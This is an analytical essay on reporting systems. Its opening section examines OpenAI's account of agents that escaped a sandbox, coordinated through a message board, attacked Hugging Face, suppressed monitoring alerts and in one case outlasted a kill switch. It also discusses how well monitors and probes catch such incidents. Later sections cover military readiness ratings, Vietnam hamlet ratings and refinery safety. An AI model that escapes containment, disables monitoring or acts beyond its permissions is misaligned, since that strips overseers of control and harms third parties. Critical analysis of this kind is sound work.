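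Still, the replay is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch the next incident. OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitors' recall for the types of behaviour that occurred in this one. If the replayed monitors included those improvements, as seems likely, the result mainly shows that they can recognise a case their developers had already studied. The replay was also OpenAI's own reconstruction, without published independent validation. A replay of one incident also cannot show how many false alarms the monitors raise in a normal week, which affects how seriously responders take a page.

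The choice of starting point also matters. Thirty hours before the first disclosure of Hugging Face's secrets was late on the evening of 9 July. That roughly matches the night an agent broke out of its sandbox and then reached the internet, so the replay probably counts from there. But agents had already reached the internet on 8 July, more than 76 hours before the breach, and before that on 26 May. An alert on 9 July would have been much better than the one OpenAI got on 19 July, but it would still have come six weeks after people first saw the problem.

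The claim also depends on whether a warning from a better monitor would have led responders to stop the agents. On 27 June they had two weeks' notice, rather than 30 hours, and the run continued. OpenAI's prediction therefore depends at least as much on the new pause rule as on the monitors.

Evidence from outside the replay is more mixed. The monitors quickly detected the September DNS escape, which is better evidence than the replay because the event was new. However, it again involved an agent reaching the internet, which the monitors' developers had good reason to look for. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, a Ukrainian news report, says METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safeguards and found several weaknesses.

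Even with good detection, the 30-minute rule would fail if an alert never arrived or a stop order did not work. According to the Associated Press, California's lawsuit notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

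OpenAI's new system could help it estimate how many problems its activation probes miss. The reviewer model receives the activity that the probes flag, plus a random 5% sample of the traffic they don't flag. If the reviewer found three real problems in that sample, the probes would have missed about 60 in all. This estimate would be rough and would exclude problems that the reviewer also misses, but it would be more informative than another replay of July.

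### What critics say the investigation left out

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. These failures need different remedies. More monitoring would help with missed signs, but for the signals of late May and 27 June, OpenAI needed people to pass on what they already knew and stop the run.

OpenAI accepts some of this, but more mildly in its technical report than in the accompanying blog post, published the same day. The report, the longer of the two, says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post says they "should have", and attributes the incident partly to weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early signs.

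In OpenAI's defence, the signals are much easier to pick out now than they were then. A note asking for a missing file is hardly alarming, and its researchers later had to review millions of training and evaluation runs to trace how the behaviour developed. This defence works for the first notes on 12 May but is less convincing for 27 June, when responders already had evidence of the message board and the movement through the network.

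In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026), the commentator thezvi, objects that the technical report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning and treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The first objection matters more for understanding the reporting chain, because readers can learn what many of the agents were thinking, often word for word, but not why a person decided an evaluation could continue.

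The independent investigation by METR and Redwood examined the agents' behaviour and found that about 1,200 of them had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call those details scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying. Because the investigation concerned the models, the public account of what staff and leaders knew comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

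David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, sees a more general cause in the company's practice of fixing problems only once they emerge. He argues that it should learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, which build in more redundancy. At a conference in November, Altman defended releasing systems step by step, arguing that some risks appear only in contact with the real world. That argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the company notices and acts on what each step reveals. In May and June, OpenAI had the lessons available before the damage occurred and did not use them.

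California's complaint goes further, alleging that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. A company spokesperson replies in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The state is seeking financial penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. A trial could reveal internal messages from May and June, which would be far better evidence than either side's summary.

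The suit also concerns access that OpenAI did not discover at the time, including the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The California Attorney General includes attacks on foreign government databases with sensitive health information among those that OpenAI and others identified after the Hugging Face attack. If these are the same events, OpenAI discovered the access at least a week and a half after it happened, and possibly much later. The access would also have happened before the 5 July response, so checking everywhere the agents had been at that point might have revealed it. OpenAI says it has since notified affected organisations.

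In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing the processes and working practices behind its response to the early signals. It does not appear to have published the results by late November, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team that saw the message board in May reported it to anyone. If the team did not report it, the new route for employees to flag incidents is probably the more important remedy. If the team did report it and someone decided that no action was necessary, the severity triggers and the rules on who can stop a run matter more.

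## Readiness ratings in the US armed forces

Combat and support units in the US armed forces regularly report how ready they are for war. Each report includes a C-level, a single number from 1 (best) to 5 that summarizes the condition of what may be several hundred people and their equipment. Senior officers and civilian leaders use the reports to plan operations and decide where to send people, spare parts and money. Congress gets a much shorter version twice a year.

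Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, requires the Department of Defense to measure readiness in an "objective, accurate, and timely manner" and to use one system for all the services. That system is the Defense Readiness Reporting System (DRRS). Congress added the basic requirement in 1998 and in 2018 gave the services until October 2020 to replace their own versions with a common one.

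### How a unit gets its C-level

The method comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Force Readiness Reporting* (2011). The Department of Defense's *Readiness Reporting Guidance for the Defense Readiness Reporting System* (2024) changes some of the rules but still takes its definition of the C-level from the Joint Chiefs' instruction. The definitions are roughly as follows.

| Level | What the unit can do |
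|---|---|
| C-1 | Its full wartime missions, with no need to make up for shortages |
| C-2 | Most of its wartime missions, with little or no need to make up for shortages |
| C-3 | Many parts of its wartime missions, but with less flexibility and more risk to the unit |
| C-4 | Parts of its wartime missions if ordered, but it needs more resources or training first |
| C-5 | Not ready for its wartime missions because of a planned change such as an overhaul or new equipment |

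Staff score the unit in four areas: personnel (P), equipment and supplies on hand (S), equipment condition (R) and training (T). They convert percentages into levels from 1 to 4, and the worst of the four levels becomes the unit's C-level. This is the worst-value rule from the worked example, applied within one unit.

The table shows the calculation for a fictional Marine battalion. The numbers are invented, but the thresholds are those of the 2011 instruction.

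| Area | What staff count | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | People available | 558 of 600 (93%) | P-1 |
| Personnel | Qualified people in critical specialties | 94 of 120 (78%) | P-2 |
| Equipment on hand | Armoured vehicles | 41 of 44 (93%) | S-1 |
| Equipment on hand | Support equipment | 184 of 200 (92%) | S-1 |
| Equipment condition | Armoured vehicles in working order | 28 of 41 (68%) | R-3 |
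| Equipment condition | Support equipment in working order | 160 of 184 (87%) | R-2 |
| Training | Crews ready | 35 of 40 (88%) | T-1 |

Where an area has two measures, staff take the worse one, which gives P-2, S-1, R-3 and T-1. Too many of the battalion's armoured vehicles are broken, and the resulting R-3 makes the whole battalion C-3.

A small change in the number of working vehicles affects the rating only if it moves the battalion across a threshold. If mechanics repair one more vehicle, 71% are in working order and the battalion rises to C-2. If three more break down instead, the figure falls to 61% and the battalion stays at C-3.

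The rating can also improve without any repairs. Suppose the battalion hands three of its broken vehicles to another unit for maintenance that will take more than a week. Under the 2011 rules, the battalion no longer counts them as its own. It now has 38 of the 44 vehicles it needs (86%, or S-2), and 28 of those 38 work (74%, or R-2). Its rating rises to C-2, although it has the same 28 working vehicles as before. The transfer is proper, since broken vehicles should go for repair, but a general who sees only the C-level would think the battalion had become more capable.

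The same C-level can mean different things in different units. A battalion can be C-3 because it lacks vehicles, trained crews or both. An R-1 rating requires 75% of aircraft to be in working order, but 90% of armoured vehicles. Under the 2011 rules, a Navy ship may report one level better than its worst mission area if only one area is rated that low. Some types of unit don't have to measure every area, and their C-level is the worst of the areas they do measure.

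C-levels mainly show whether a unit has the people, equipment and training it is supposed to have. The Joint Chiefs' instruction warns that C-levels alone do not predict how the unit will perform in combat.

### The case for the commander's judgement

A commander often knows things about a unit that the percentages don't measure. The 2011 instruction lists many of them, including morale, turnover among key people since the last major exercise, older equipment that could replace a missing item, and a unit's proven ability to speed up maintenance. Suppose the mechanics in the fictional battalion returned eight vehicles to service in two days during their last exercise. If they could do it again, 36 of 41 vehicles would work, and C-2 would be a fairer description than C-3.

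Commanders can also use judgement to correct a rating that is too high. A unit may have 86% of its critical specialists, enough for P-1 on that measure, but lack the only two people who can repair its radar. Under the instruction, commanders in this position should be particularly cautious about reporting C-1, even if the arithmetic supports it.

For these reasons, the 2011 rules let commanders raise or lower the overall C-level if they stated the reason clearly in the report. They could not change the scores for the four areas. Anyone with access could therefore compare the area scores with the overall level and read why they differed. More senior commanders could add remarks but could not change a subordinate's rating or delay the report.

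The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction reversed this. A commander may no longer raise or lower the C-level on subjective grounds unless a general or admiral in the chain of command waives the ban. The report must then name the officer who granted the waiver, give the reasons for the change, and describe what the unit has done about the problem.

The new rule makes it harder for a commander to hide a shortage by raising the C-level. But it also applies to downgrades, so a lieutenant colonel who thinks his battalion is worse than its scores indicate needs a general's permission to lower the C-level. He can still put his concerns in the comments, where a busy reader is less likely to see them. The rule's effect on accuracy depends on how often commanders' changes were right, and counting the changes isn't enough to determine that.

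### Yes, qualified yes or no

DRRS also reports whether a unit can do specific jobs. The Department of Defense's *Handbook for Conducting Mission Assessments in DRRS* (2005) describes this as the main difference from earlier systems. Commanders assess the unit against a list of mission-essential tasks, each with a standard the unit must meet and the conditions it should expect, such as terrain and weather.

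The possible answers are yes, qualified yes and no. "Yes" means the unit can do the task to the standard under the stated conditions. "Qualified yes" means it can do most of the task, or do it under most of the conditions. "No" means it cannot currently do the task to the standard. Commanders assess the mission as a whole in the same way. If the unit is not fully capable, they must explain what is wrong, recommend ways to reduce the problem, and estimate when it will be.

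The 2024 instruction distinguishes between a unit's core mission, the job it was designed for, and any mission a higher authority has currently assigned to it. A unit at C-3 or C-4 cannot be fully capable of its core mission, but it may be fully capable of an assigned one that needs fewer resources. The fictional battalion might be rated C-3, with a "qualified yes" for armoured reconnaissance and a "yes" for guarding an evacuation with 12 vehicles. A planner who saw only the C-level could wrongly reject the battalion for the evacuation, while one who saw only the "yes" could wrongly send it to a major war.

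Commanders must consider judgement and experience, among other factors, in these assessments. The 2024 rules therefore restrict the commander's judgement in one part of the report and require it in another. This division seems sensible because a count of working vehicles should mean the same in every battalion, while whether 28 vehicles are enough depends on the mission.

### From the battalion to Congress

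Units must update their ratings at least once a month, and within 24 hours of any event that changes their overall status. The reports go into a shared database, which keeps the original record when a headquarters writes a summary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that DRRS combines commanders' reports so that staff can compare resources, training and mission capability across the services.

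Above the unit level, reporting relies much more on staff-written assessments of larger forces. In the U.S. Space Force, for example, each field command has a readiness office that manages its units' reports and, on request, gives headquarters material for the joint review and the report to Congress. An older U.S. Navy instruction requires fleet commands to submit their assessments and then review the consolidated version.

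| Who reads it | What they receive | What is mostly missing by then |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's commander and staff | Records on individual people, vehicles and training | |
| DRRS users in the Department of Defense | Area scores, C-level, mission ratings, comments and some supporting data | Doubts and details that the commander did not report |
| Service headquarters and combatant commands | Assessments of larger forces, plus access to the unit reports | Differences between units, unless staff look them up |
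| The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Assessments from the services and combatant commands | Most individual units |
| Congress | The main problems, their causes, planned remedies and a summary of ratings | Most unit reports and the reasons for changes to individual ratings |

The 2011 instruction gives full access to the readiness data on all registered units to the services, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the combatant commands, which are the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. An officer in the Pentagon who notices several C-3 battalions can therefore find out whether they lack people or working vehicles. The Department also keeps the historical records online, so staff can check whether a problem is new.

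Congress does not have direct access to the readiness database. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to send it a written readiness report within 30 days of the end of the second and fourth quarters of each year, and to brief it after the other two. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs also sends Congress a separate review after the first and third quarters, with an assessment from each combatant commander. A problem that appears in early April may not reach Congress in the Secretary's written report until late July, although it should be in the Pentagon's database within a day.

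The Secretary's report has to describe each readiness problem, its cause, and what the Department will do about it in the short term. It also covers ratings for "key force elements", serious accidents, and how often units take working parts from one vehicle or aircraft to fix another. These details are far more useful to a legislator than a national average of C-levels would be. But officials in the Department choose how to describe the problems, and a legislator cannot check their descriptions against a battalion's own report.

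Secrecy also limits what the report can include. The law requires an unclassified version and allows the Department to add a classified one. Combined readiness data may have a higher classification than the individual reports, since a list of every weak battalion would be more useful to an enemy than a report on one.

Congress has asked for less detail over time about commanders' changes to readiness ratings. The *2018 US Code* (2018) required a quarterly report on each upgrade or downgrade, with the commander's reasons. Congress removed that report in 2019, but the general readiness report still had to summarise each change and the reasons for it. In December 2024, Congress replaced these summaries with the total number of upgrades and downgrades in each service.

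Congress now requires only a count of commanders' upgrades and downgrades, although commanders must explain these changes more fully inside the Department. The change in the law came less than two weeks after the Department's new instruction took effect. If a report shows 40 upgrades and 10 downgrades in the Army, the reader cannot tell whether the 40 reflected sound judgement or wishful thinking. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10*, a later version of the law also requires only a count of Class C accidents, though the Department must still list the more serious accidents in Classes A and B.

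### News that cannot wait for a rating

A 24-hour deadline suits a readiness database but is far too slow for a commander whose unit is under attack, so units use other reports for urgent news. They send situation reports, which are short accounts of what is happening in their area, on a fixed schedule and whenever something important changes. For events that may concern national leaders, units can alert the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon without waiting for the news to pass through every headquarters in between.

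Commanders also decide in advance what they must hear about immediately. These commander's critical information requirements are facts on which an important decision depends. US joint doctrine divides them into priority intelligence requirements, which cover the enemy and the surroundings, and friendly force information requirements, which cover the commander's own side.

Suppose a brigade commander plans to cross a river with three bridging companies and would have to choose another crossing point if she lost one. She therefore puts the loss of any bridging company on her list of events to be woken for. If a duty officer hears at 3 a.m. that enemy fire has destroyed one company's bridges, he wakes her. The next situation report covers the attack and its effects on nearby units, and the company updates its readiness rating within 24 hours. Both reports are useful, but only the 3 a.m. call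 gives her time to change the crossing.

With the list, the duty officer doesn't have to guess what the commander would want to be woken for. The list works only if the commander has thought about the right decisions. She also needs to keep it short and revise it as the operation develops, because staff following an old list may wake her about a bridge her troops crossed yesterday.

### Officers who certify what they have not done

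The rules for calculating a C-level matter less if the figures that go into it are false. In *Lying to Ourselves*, a study published by the Army War College, Wong and Gerras (2015) found that dishonesty was surprisingly common in the military and that the institution often encouraged it. They argue that the Army gives units more requirements than they can meet, then asks officers to certify that they have met them. They cite Wong's 2002 count of 297 days of mandatory training, which company commanders had to fit into 256 available days.

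An officer in this position can report failure every year or certify training that was not completed. If officers in other units certify incomplete training, an honest report makes her unit look worse than theirs. Charles Allen, a colleague of the two researchers, summarises their results in *Army's paradox*, writing that officers falsify battlefield reports, training certifications and personnel evaluations, and that senior leaders have come to distrust the Army's own assessments.

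Some of the false reports involve little intent to deceive. Task & Purpose's *There's A Systemic Lack Of Integrity Among Military Leaders* gives the example of vehicles that a motor pool reports as ready because nobody has tried to drive them. If four of the 28 vehicles reported as ready in the fictional battalion were like this and didn't work, only 24 of the 41 (59%) would be working, and the battalion would be C-4 instead of C-3.

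False training records could be harder to notice. If 5 of the battalion's 35 ready crews had not done the training listed on their certificates, the true figure would be 30 of 40, or T-2 instead of T-1. The C-level would still be C-3 because the vehicles are in a worse state. The false certificates would affect the C-level only after the battalion had fixed its other problems and reported C-1.

The study shows that officers report false C-levels, but not how often. Wong and Gerras held discussion groups with dozens of officers. A critical review by How To Lt Blog describes the participants as captains and more senior officers, Department of the Army staff and some civilians, and criticizes the study for relying entirely on their own accounts. Officers have little reason to invent stories of their own dishonesty, so these accounts are good evidence that the practice exists. However, the researchers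 did not check a sample of reports against the units they described, and people in a group may exaggerate once others have confessed.

Many of the examples are also minor, such as a soldier's weight on an evaluation and a shipping container of surplus sunglasses. Wong and Gerras accept that they may have described an old habit of large bureaucracies. But they found similar behaviour in combat zones, where one might expect officers to be stricter about the truth. An officer who has learned to sign falsely for a trivial requirement may find it easier to do the same for an important one, but the study does not measure how often that happens.

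The Army had already tried to reduce the incentive to exaggerate. An older version of the Army regulation on unit status reports tells commanders to "neither mask nor exaggerate readiness deficiencies". Another version says the report is ["not a unit report card"]([S30]) and that superiors should not use it to compare commanders.

 That advice is hard to follow, because the people who read the U.S. Army's reports also decide on their subordinates' careers.

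The 2024 instruction calls for more automation, with DRRS drawing figures directly from personnel, equipment and training databases. This removes some opportunities to adjust a number while preparing the report. But neither automation nor the ban on subjective changes helps if an officer entered a false training record in the first place. A false record is harder to spot than a commander's upgrade, which had a written reason beside it, because it looks exactly like a true one.

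### What the auditors have examined

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can examine the information behind the Department's summaries. In March 2026, Diana Maurer, a GAO director, told a Senate subcommittee that US military readiness had declined over the past two decades. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2026) attributes the decline to constant operations, ageing equipment and difficulty modernising the forces. The Department still needed to act on more than 150 of GAO's nearly 200 recommendations.

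That backlog suggests that better information alone does not lead to repairs. Congress and the Department knew about many of these problems and had specific advice on fixing them. Some recommendations may be expensive or slow to carry out, so the number still open is only a rough measure of neglect.

For this work, GAO analysed the services' own information on readiness, maintenance, personnel and training, and interviewed officials. Using several kinds of records makes it easier to find contradictions, such as a unit that reports good equipment but has many overdue repairs. It is less likely to expose a training certificate that is false in every database. The testimony was about the state of the forces, so it should not count as a test of whether individual C-levels are accurate.

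According to Legis1 (2026), GAO found in a more recent report, dated 14 May 2026, that delays had grown considerably since 2019 at the three Air Force complexes that do major aircraft maintenance. GAO also concluded that the Air Force needs to fix how it tracks those delays.

A squadron's rating would not show them clearly either. Under the 2011 rules, a squadron does not count aircraft in scheduled depot maintenance as its own. If it needs 24 aircraft and 4 are at the depot, it has 83% of what it needs and reports S-2. The rating is the same whether the four are due back tomorrow or already a year late, so a general who wants to know when the squadron will be at full strength also needs the depot's records.

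## The monthly hamlet ratings of the Vietnam War

In January 1967, American officials in South Vietnam began rating the country's hamlets every month to learn whether the government they supported was winning control of the countryside from the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents. They called the campaign for control pacification and the ratings the Hamlet Evaluation System. A hamlet was part of a village, and the average village had five. The file sizes in *Hamlet Evaluation System Files* (2023), documentation held by the US National Archives (NARA), imply that the ratings covered about 12,400 hamlets a month in 1967.

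The American adviser in each district scored the hamlets. Province-level staff reviewed his worksheets, and the US military command in Saigon entered them into a computer. An office in the Pentagon used the data in reports to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary of Defense and the President. A month's file could hold more than 200,000 scores. The most condensed result was one national figure, the percentage of people living in "relatively secure" hamlets.

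### Eighteen scores and one letter

The adviser graded each hamlet from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 indicators. Nine covered security, including recent attacks, the Viet Cong's secret political organisation and the hamlet's defence plan. The other nine covered development, including schools, medical care, public works and local government. He did not score hamlets under Viet Cong control, which had their own category.

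The computer counted an A as 5 and an E as 1, then averaged all 18 scores. An average of 4.50 or more made the hamlet an A, 3.50 a B, 2.50 a C and 1.50 a D. The command defined A, B and C hamlets as relatively secure, and D and E hamlets as contested.

The command's guide gives the example of a hamlet with three As, four Bs and two Cs for security, and two Cs, four Ds and three Es for development. The table compares it with an invented hamlet that has the opposite scores.

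| | Hamlet in the guide | Opposite hamlet |
|---|---|---|
| Security, out of 45 | 37 | 17 |
| Development, out of 45 | 17 | 37 |
| Total, out of 90 | 54 | 54 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Grade | C | C |

Both hamlets count as relatively secure. The first is well defended but poor. The second has good schools and clinics, but its security scores average 1.9, which would be a D if security were graded alone. The guide describes a D hamlet as one where the Viet Cong are active at night and terrorism and taxation continue.

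The rule would even give a C to a hamlet with an E on every security indicator and a B on every development indicator, since its score of 45 is just enough. Few real hamlets probably fit that description, because officials would struggle to run a clinic under regular attack, but milder cases are plausible.

NARA notes that the grades gave more weight to social and economic development than the reports they replaced did, so they may have measured lasting progress better. This is a fair argument for including schools in a measure of pacification, but a weaker one for calling the result "secure". The command also published separate monthly grades for security and development, so officials could look up security alone.

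### How the national figure could rise by itself

The letter grades also hid a lot of change. A hamlet scoring anywhere from 45 to 62 was graded C, so one at 62 could drop a grade on 17 of its 18 indicators without affecting the national figure. Losing one more point would then move all its inhabitants from "relatively secure" to "contested".

The percentage could rise without any hamlet becoming safer. Suppose an area has 100,000 people, and 60,000 of them live in hamlets rated A, B or C. Each row below shows a separate change from that starting point.

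| What happens | People in A, B and C hamlets | Total population | "Relatively secure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 people flee from contested hamlets to a B hamlet | 70,000 | 100,000 | 70% |
| A D hamlet of 5,000 people gets better medical care, and its score rises from 44 to 45 | 65,000 | 100,000 | 65% |
| A new estimate adds 10,000 people to a secure town | 70,000 | 110,000 | 64% |

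The refugees in the second row may well be safer than before. But the government has gained no territory, and a planner would be wrong to read 70% as a sign that its troops are winning the countryside. This is the same change-of-mix effect as in the worked example's two fleets. If everyone leaves a contested hamlet, it stays on the list as "abandoned" with a population of zero and no longer lowers the percentage.

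Population estimates were a source of doubt. The hamlet records include a code that rates the reliability of the population figure as high, low or undetermined. Province staff rarely disagreed with a district adviser over substance, and when they did, it was mostly about population.

### Thirteen minutes per hamlet

The US Army commissioned an outside test of the system within months of its launch. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) interviewed advisers in 40 districts for *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, which they wrote for the Simulmatics Corporation, a research contractor. Advisers' teams spent an average of 12.3 hours a month consolidating information, rating hamlets and completing forms. The fastest team took 45 minutes and the slowest took 40 hours.

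The 40 districts were about 18% of those with advisers, which suggests there were about 220 such districts, averaging 56 hamlets each. On that basis, a typical hamlet got about 13 minutes a month. This excludes the time advisers spent gathering information. They did that alongside their other duties and could not estimate how long it took.

Many advisers had not recently seen the places they were grading. Of the six who had 80 or more hamlets to rate, only one visited at least 80% of them. Danger also kept advisers away. In the districts they considered least secure, 7 of 11 advisers visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets, so they had less first-hand knowledge of the places where the security scores mattered most.

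The advisers relied on other people for the rest of their information. Three quarters named the Vietnamese district chief as a source, although the ratings partly measured how well his own administration was doing. More than half had no training in Vietnamese.

The questions also caused trouble. Of the 40 advisers, 28 found it difficult to translate what happened in a hamlet into the system's terms. Some gave hamlets an E for medical care because no medical team visited, even though a good government clinic was five kilometres away. The full guidelines allowed a higher score, but these advisers had read only the worksheet. Others pointed out that the form gave no credit for Catholic schools or for private business, which in some districts had done more for the economy than the government.

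The system let advisers record their doubts by giving each group of indicators a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Only 13 of the 40 advisers considered this rating essential, and most of the others said it was too ambiguous to be of much value.

### Asking the villagers

To check the grades, Pool and colleagues sent students from Saigon University to 106 hamlets, where they interviewed 543 inhabitants and 66 local officials. The researchers scored the answers on the official scale and compared the results with the advisers' ratings. Analysts also formed their own judgement of each hamlet from the interviews. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no such relationship.

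| Compared with the adviser's rating | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | Not calculated | Not calculated |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The study concluded that the system was "basically sound" nationally and down to the district level. One main reason was that many of the advisers' ratings came within one letter grade of the comparison ratings. The advisers' ratings were that close to the villagers' in 68.9% of hamlets, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would have produced 66.8%, because most hamlets were rated B or C. One letter grade also separates a C from a D, and so "relatively secure" from "contested".

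The low correlations don't prove the advisers were wrong. Villagers could answer only some of the questions, and the researchers had to interpret what they said. Pool and colleagues said they were measuring agreement between observers, since nobody had a true measure of pacification to compare the ratings with.

The agreement on security is moderately encouraging. Advisers were no more optimistic about security than the other sources, and perhaps slightly less so. They were considerably more optimistic about development, where agreement was also weaker. Development made up half of each grade, so these less reliable ratings could push a hamlet into the "relatively secure" total.

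The advisers overrated large hamlets more often than small ones. Their ratings were more than a full grade above the analysts' in 11 of the 27 hamlets with more than 2,500 people, compared with 5 of the 24 with fewer than 1,000. The national percentage was weighted by population, so the large hamlets also had the most influence on it.

The researchers argued that this optimism did not cast doubt on trends, because a constant bias affects every month equally. That holds only if the bias stays constant, and it may have varied with how long advisers had served. Among advisers who had been in their district for three months or less, 10 of 11 gave ratings that were on average within a grade of the analysts'. Among those who had been there longest, 8 of 13 did, and most of the rest gave higher ratings. The researchers thought the experienced men might know more, which is possible, but a turnover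 of advisers could then change an area's ratings even if nothing in the area had changed.

The interviews began in August 1967, about five months before the Tet offensive, in which communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam. The study came out on 1 May 1968, but its evidence predates the attacks, so it cannot show how well the grades reflected them. For safety, the interviewers also avoided E hamlets and those under Viet Cong control, so the study provides little evidence of how quickly an adviser would notice that a C hamlet had become an E.

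### Pressure to show progress

The advisers, like the officers who sign readiness ratings, reported to the people who assessed their careers. The study looked for signs that this affected the grades and found few. Province staff denied judging advisers by whether their ratings rose or fell. Only one adviser said that his assessor's likely reaction affected his ratings. Only two said that a Vietnamese district chief had pressed them to change a grade, and both had refused.

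The advisers gave these accounts anonymously, but an officer who had inflated his grades might still not admit it. The ratings themselves are better evidence, and they did not rise steadily during an adviser's tour. However, advisers changed fewer grades as time went on, and the researchers could not rule out that some hamlets were getting worse without anyone recording it.

The study also predicted that pressure to show progress would grow. In 1967, few senior officers in the field used the ratings for management. Some thought there was too much data, and others distrusted computer reports on principle. If commanders began to take the ratings seriously, an instruction to pay more attention to the ratings could sound like an order to show progress. The study recommended judging advisers on candour and accuracy, and letting them raise or lower a grade without justifying it to the province.

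The command's revision of the form in May 1967 had a clearer effect than ambition did. In June, between 68% and 91% of the sampled advisers changed ratings, depending on the region, compared with between 17% and 55% in the following months in three of the four regions. The researchers thought the revision might well explain the June changes. An official who compared April with July would therefore have struggled to tell changes in the countryside from changes in the form.

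The study suggested that an adviser who corrected a grade because he had learned more about a hamlet should mark the grade with an asterisk, to show that the hamlet itself had not changed.

### The 1970 revision

The Pentagon introduced a new version, HES 70, to deal with the advisers' inconsistent standards. Advisers now answered questions of fact, and a computer program graded every hamlet by the same criteria. The HES 70 records begin in July 1969 and overlap with the old system's for six months, so analysts can compare the two over that period.

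The program combined the answers in stages. It first graded the hamlet on 19 topics, such as enemy military presence, law enforcement, education and land ownership. These became six broader grades, then three for security, politics and the economy, and finally one. Experts supplied the judgements behind the weights, and the designers used Bayesian probability analysis to turn those judgements into letter grades. In general, this kind of analysis estimates how likely a set of answers would be in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on, and those probabilities are used to choose the grade that fits best.

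This made it harder to inflate a grade, since an adviser would have had to give false answers to specific questions. It also made the grade harder to understand, because an adviser in 1967 could check his hamlet's average by hand, while the 1970 grade depended on a set of weights he had not chosen.

The new version was also only partly updated each month. Each hamlet's record had space for 82 answers, of which advisers updated 21 every month and the other 61 every quarter. In the months between, the file repeated the quarterly answers. Many advisers probably welcomed this, since just over half of those interviewed in 1967 had wanted a quarterly report. But a hamlet's grade might have stayed the same from one month to the next only because its next full assessment was not yet due.

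In January 1971, the Pentagon changed the scoring again to give more weight to political factors, such as terrorism and the Viet Cong's local organisation, so a hamlet could get a different grade for the same answers. After the American advisers left in 1972, Vietnamese officials supplied the reports used to measure their own government's progress, until the records end in January 1974.

### The national total and the hamlet records

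*Are We Winning*, by the American defence research organisation CNA, lists the hamlet ratings as one of three main methods Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara used to assess the war. It concludes that the rating process was highly unreliable because it left out qualitative judgement and local context. By the end of the war, policymakers and defence leaders had dismissed the process as useless.

In *Embracing the Fog of War*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Connable (2012) argues more generally against central, quantitative assessment of counterinsurgency, using Vietnam and Afghanistan as his main examples. He considers such wars too unpredictable for it and proposes "contextual assessment" instead. A count of attacks shows why context matters. Attacks may stop because the government has driven the insurgents out, or because the insurgents are in control and have nobody left to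 fight. A local officer may know which it is, but a reader who sees only the total of hundreds of local counts can't tell.

Others have seen more value in the system. In *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, Bithorn (2014) urged commanders in Afghanistan to adopt a similar system because their own measures focused too much on enemy activity. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher found the hamlet-level data useful for research once they separated it from the national total.

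This and the 1968 study, which trusted the totals more than the individual scores, can both be right. Adding up thousands of hamlets cancels out many of the advisers' random errors, as the study assumed, but it doesn't remove distortions from refugees, revised population estimates or a definition of security that includes schools. A researcher who compares thousands of hamlet records also benefits from averaging, and can choose which scores to use.

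Several of these corrections are possible with the hamlet records but not with the national percentage alone. Each record from the original system shows whether the hamlet had a continuous series of ratings, so an analyst can follow the same hamlets over time, hold their populations fixed and look only at the security scores.

The Vietnam Special Studies Group in the Pentagon did something like this during the war. It took about ten of the answers for each hamlet, combined three months of data and sorted the hamlets by who controlled them. Some of its categories were for hamlets that could not be counted as government-controlled because they showed signs of Viet Cong activity. Under this kind of rule, a good clinic can't make up for guerrillas in the hamlet at night.

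## Safety indicators in oil refining and nuclear power

A refinery can run for decades without a major explosion, and most nuclear reactors never have a serious accident. Their managers can't measure safety by counting disasters, so they count more common problems, such as injuries, leaks, overdue repairs and unplanned shutdowns. These counts help only if they rise and fall with the risk of a disaster, and not all of them do.

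Engineers call an indicator lagging if it records harm that has already happened, and leading if it records a weakness that could cause harm later. The number of workers hurt last year is a lagging indicator, and the number of safety valves overdue for testing is a leading one. A small gas leak is partly lagging and partly leading, because it is a failure and may also be a sign of a larger one to come.

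### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, a drum at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with flammable liquid. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) describes a geyser-like release from the stack, followed by explosions and fires, in its *Investigation Digest* (2025). The CSB's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), records 15 people killed and 180 injured.

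The CSB found that most attention at Texas City had gone to the injury rate, while the wider safety culture and the management of process safety were seriously deficient. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment and preventing fires and explosions, whereas personal safety covers everyday hazards such as falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the CSB's conclusion that warning signs had existed for several years and that company officials did not intervene effectively.

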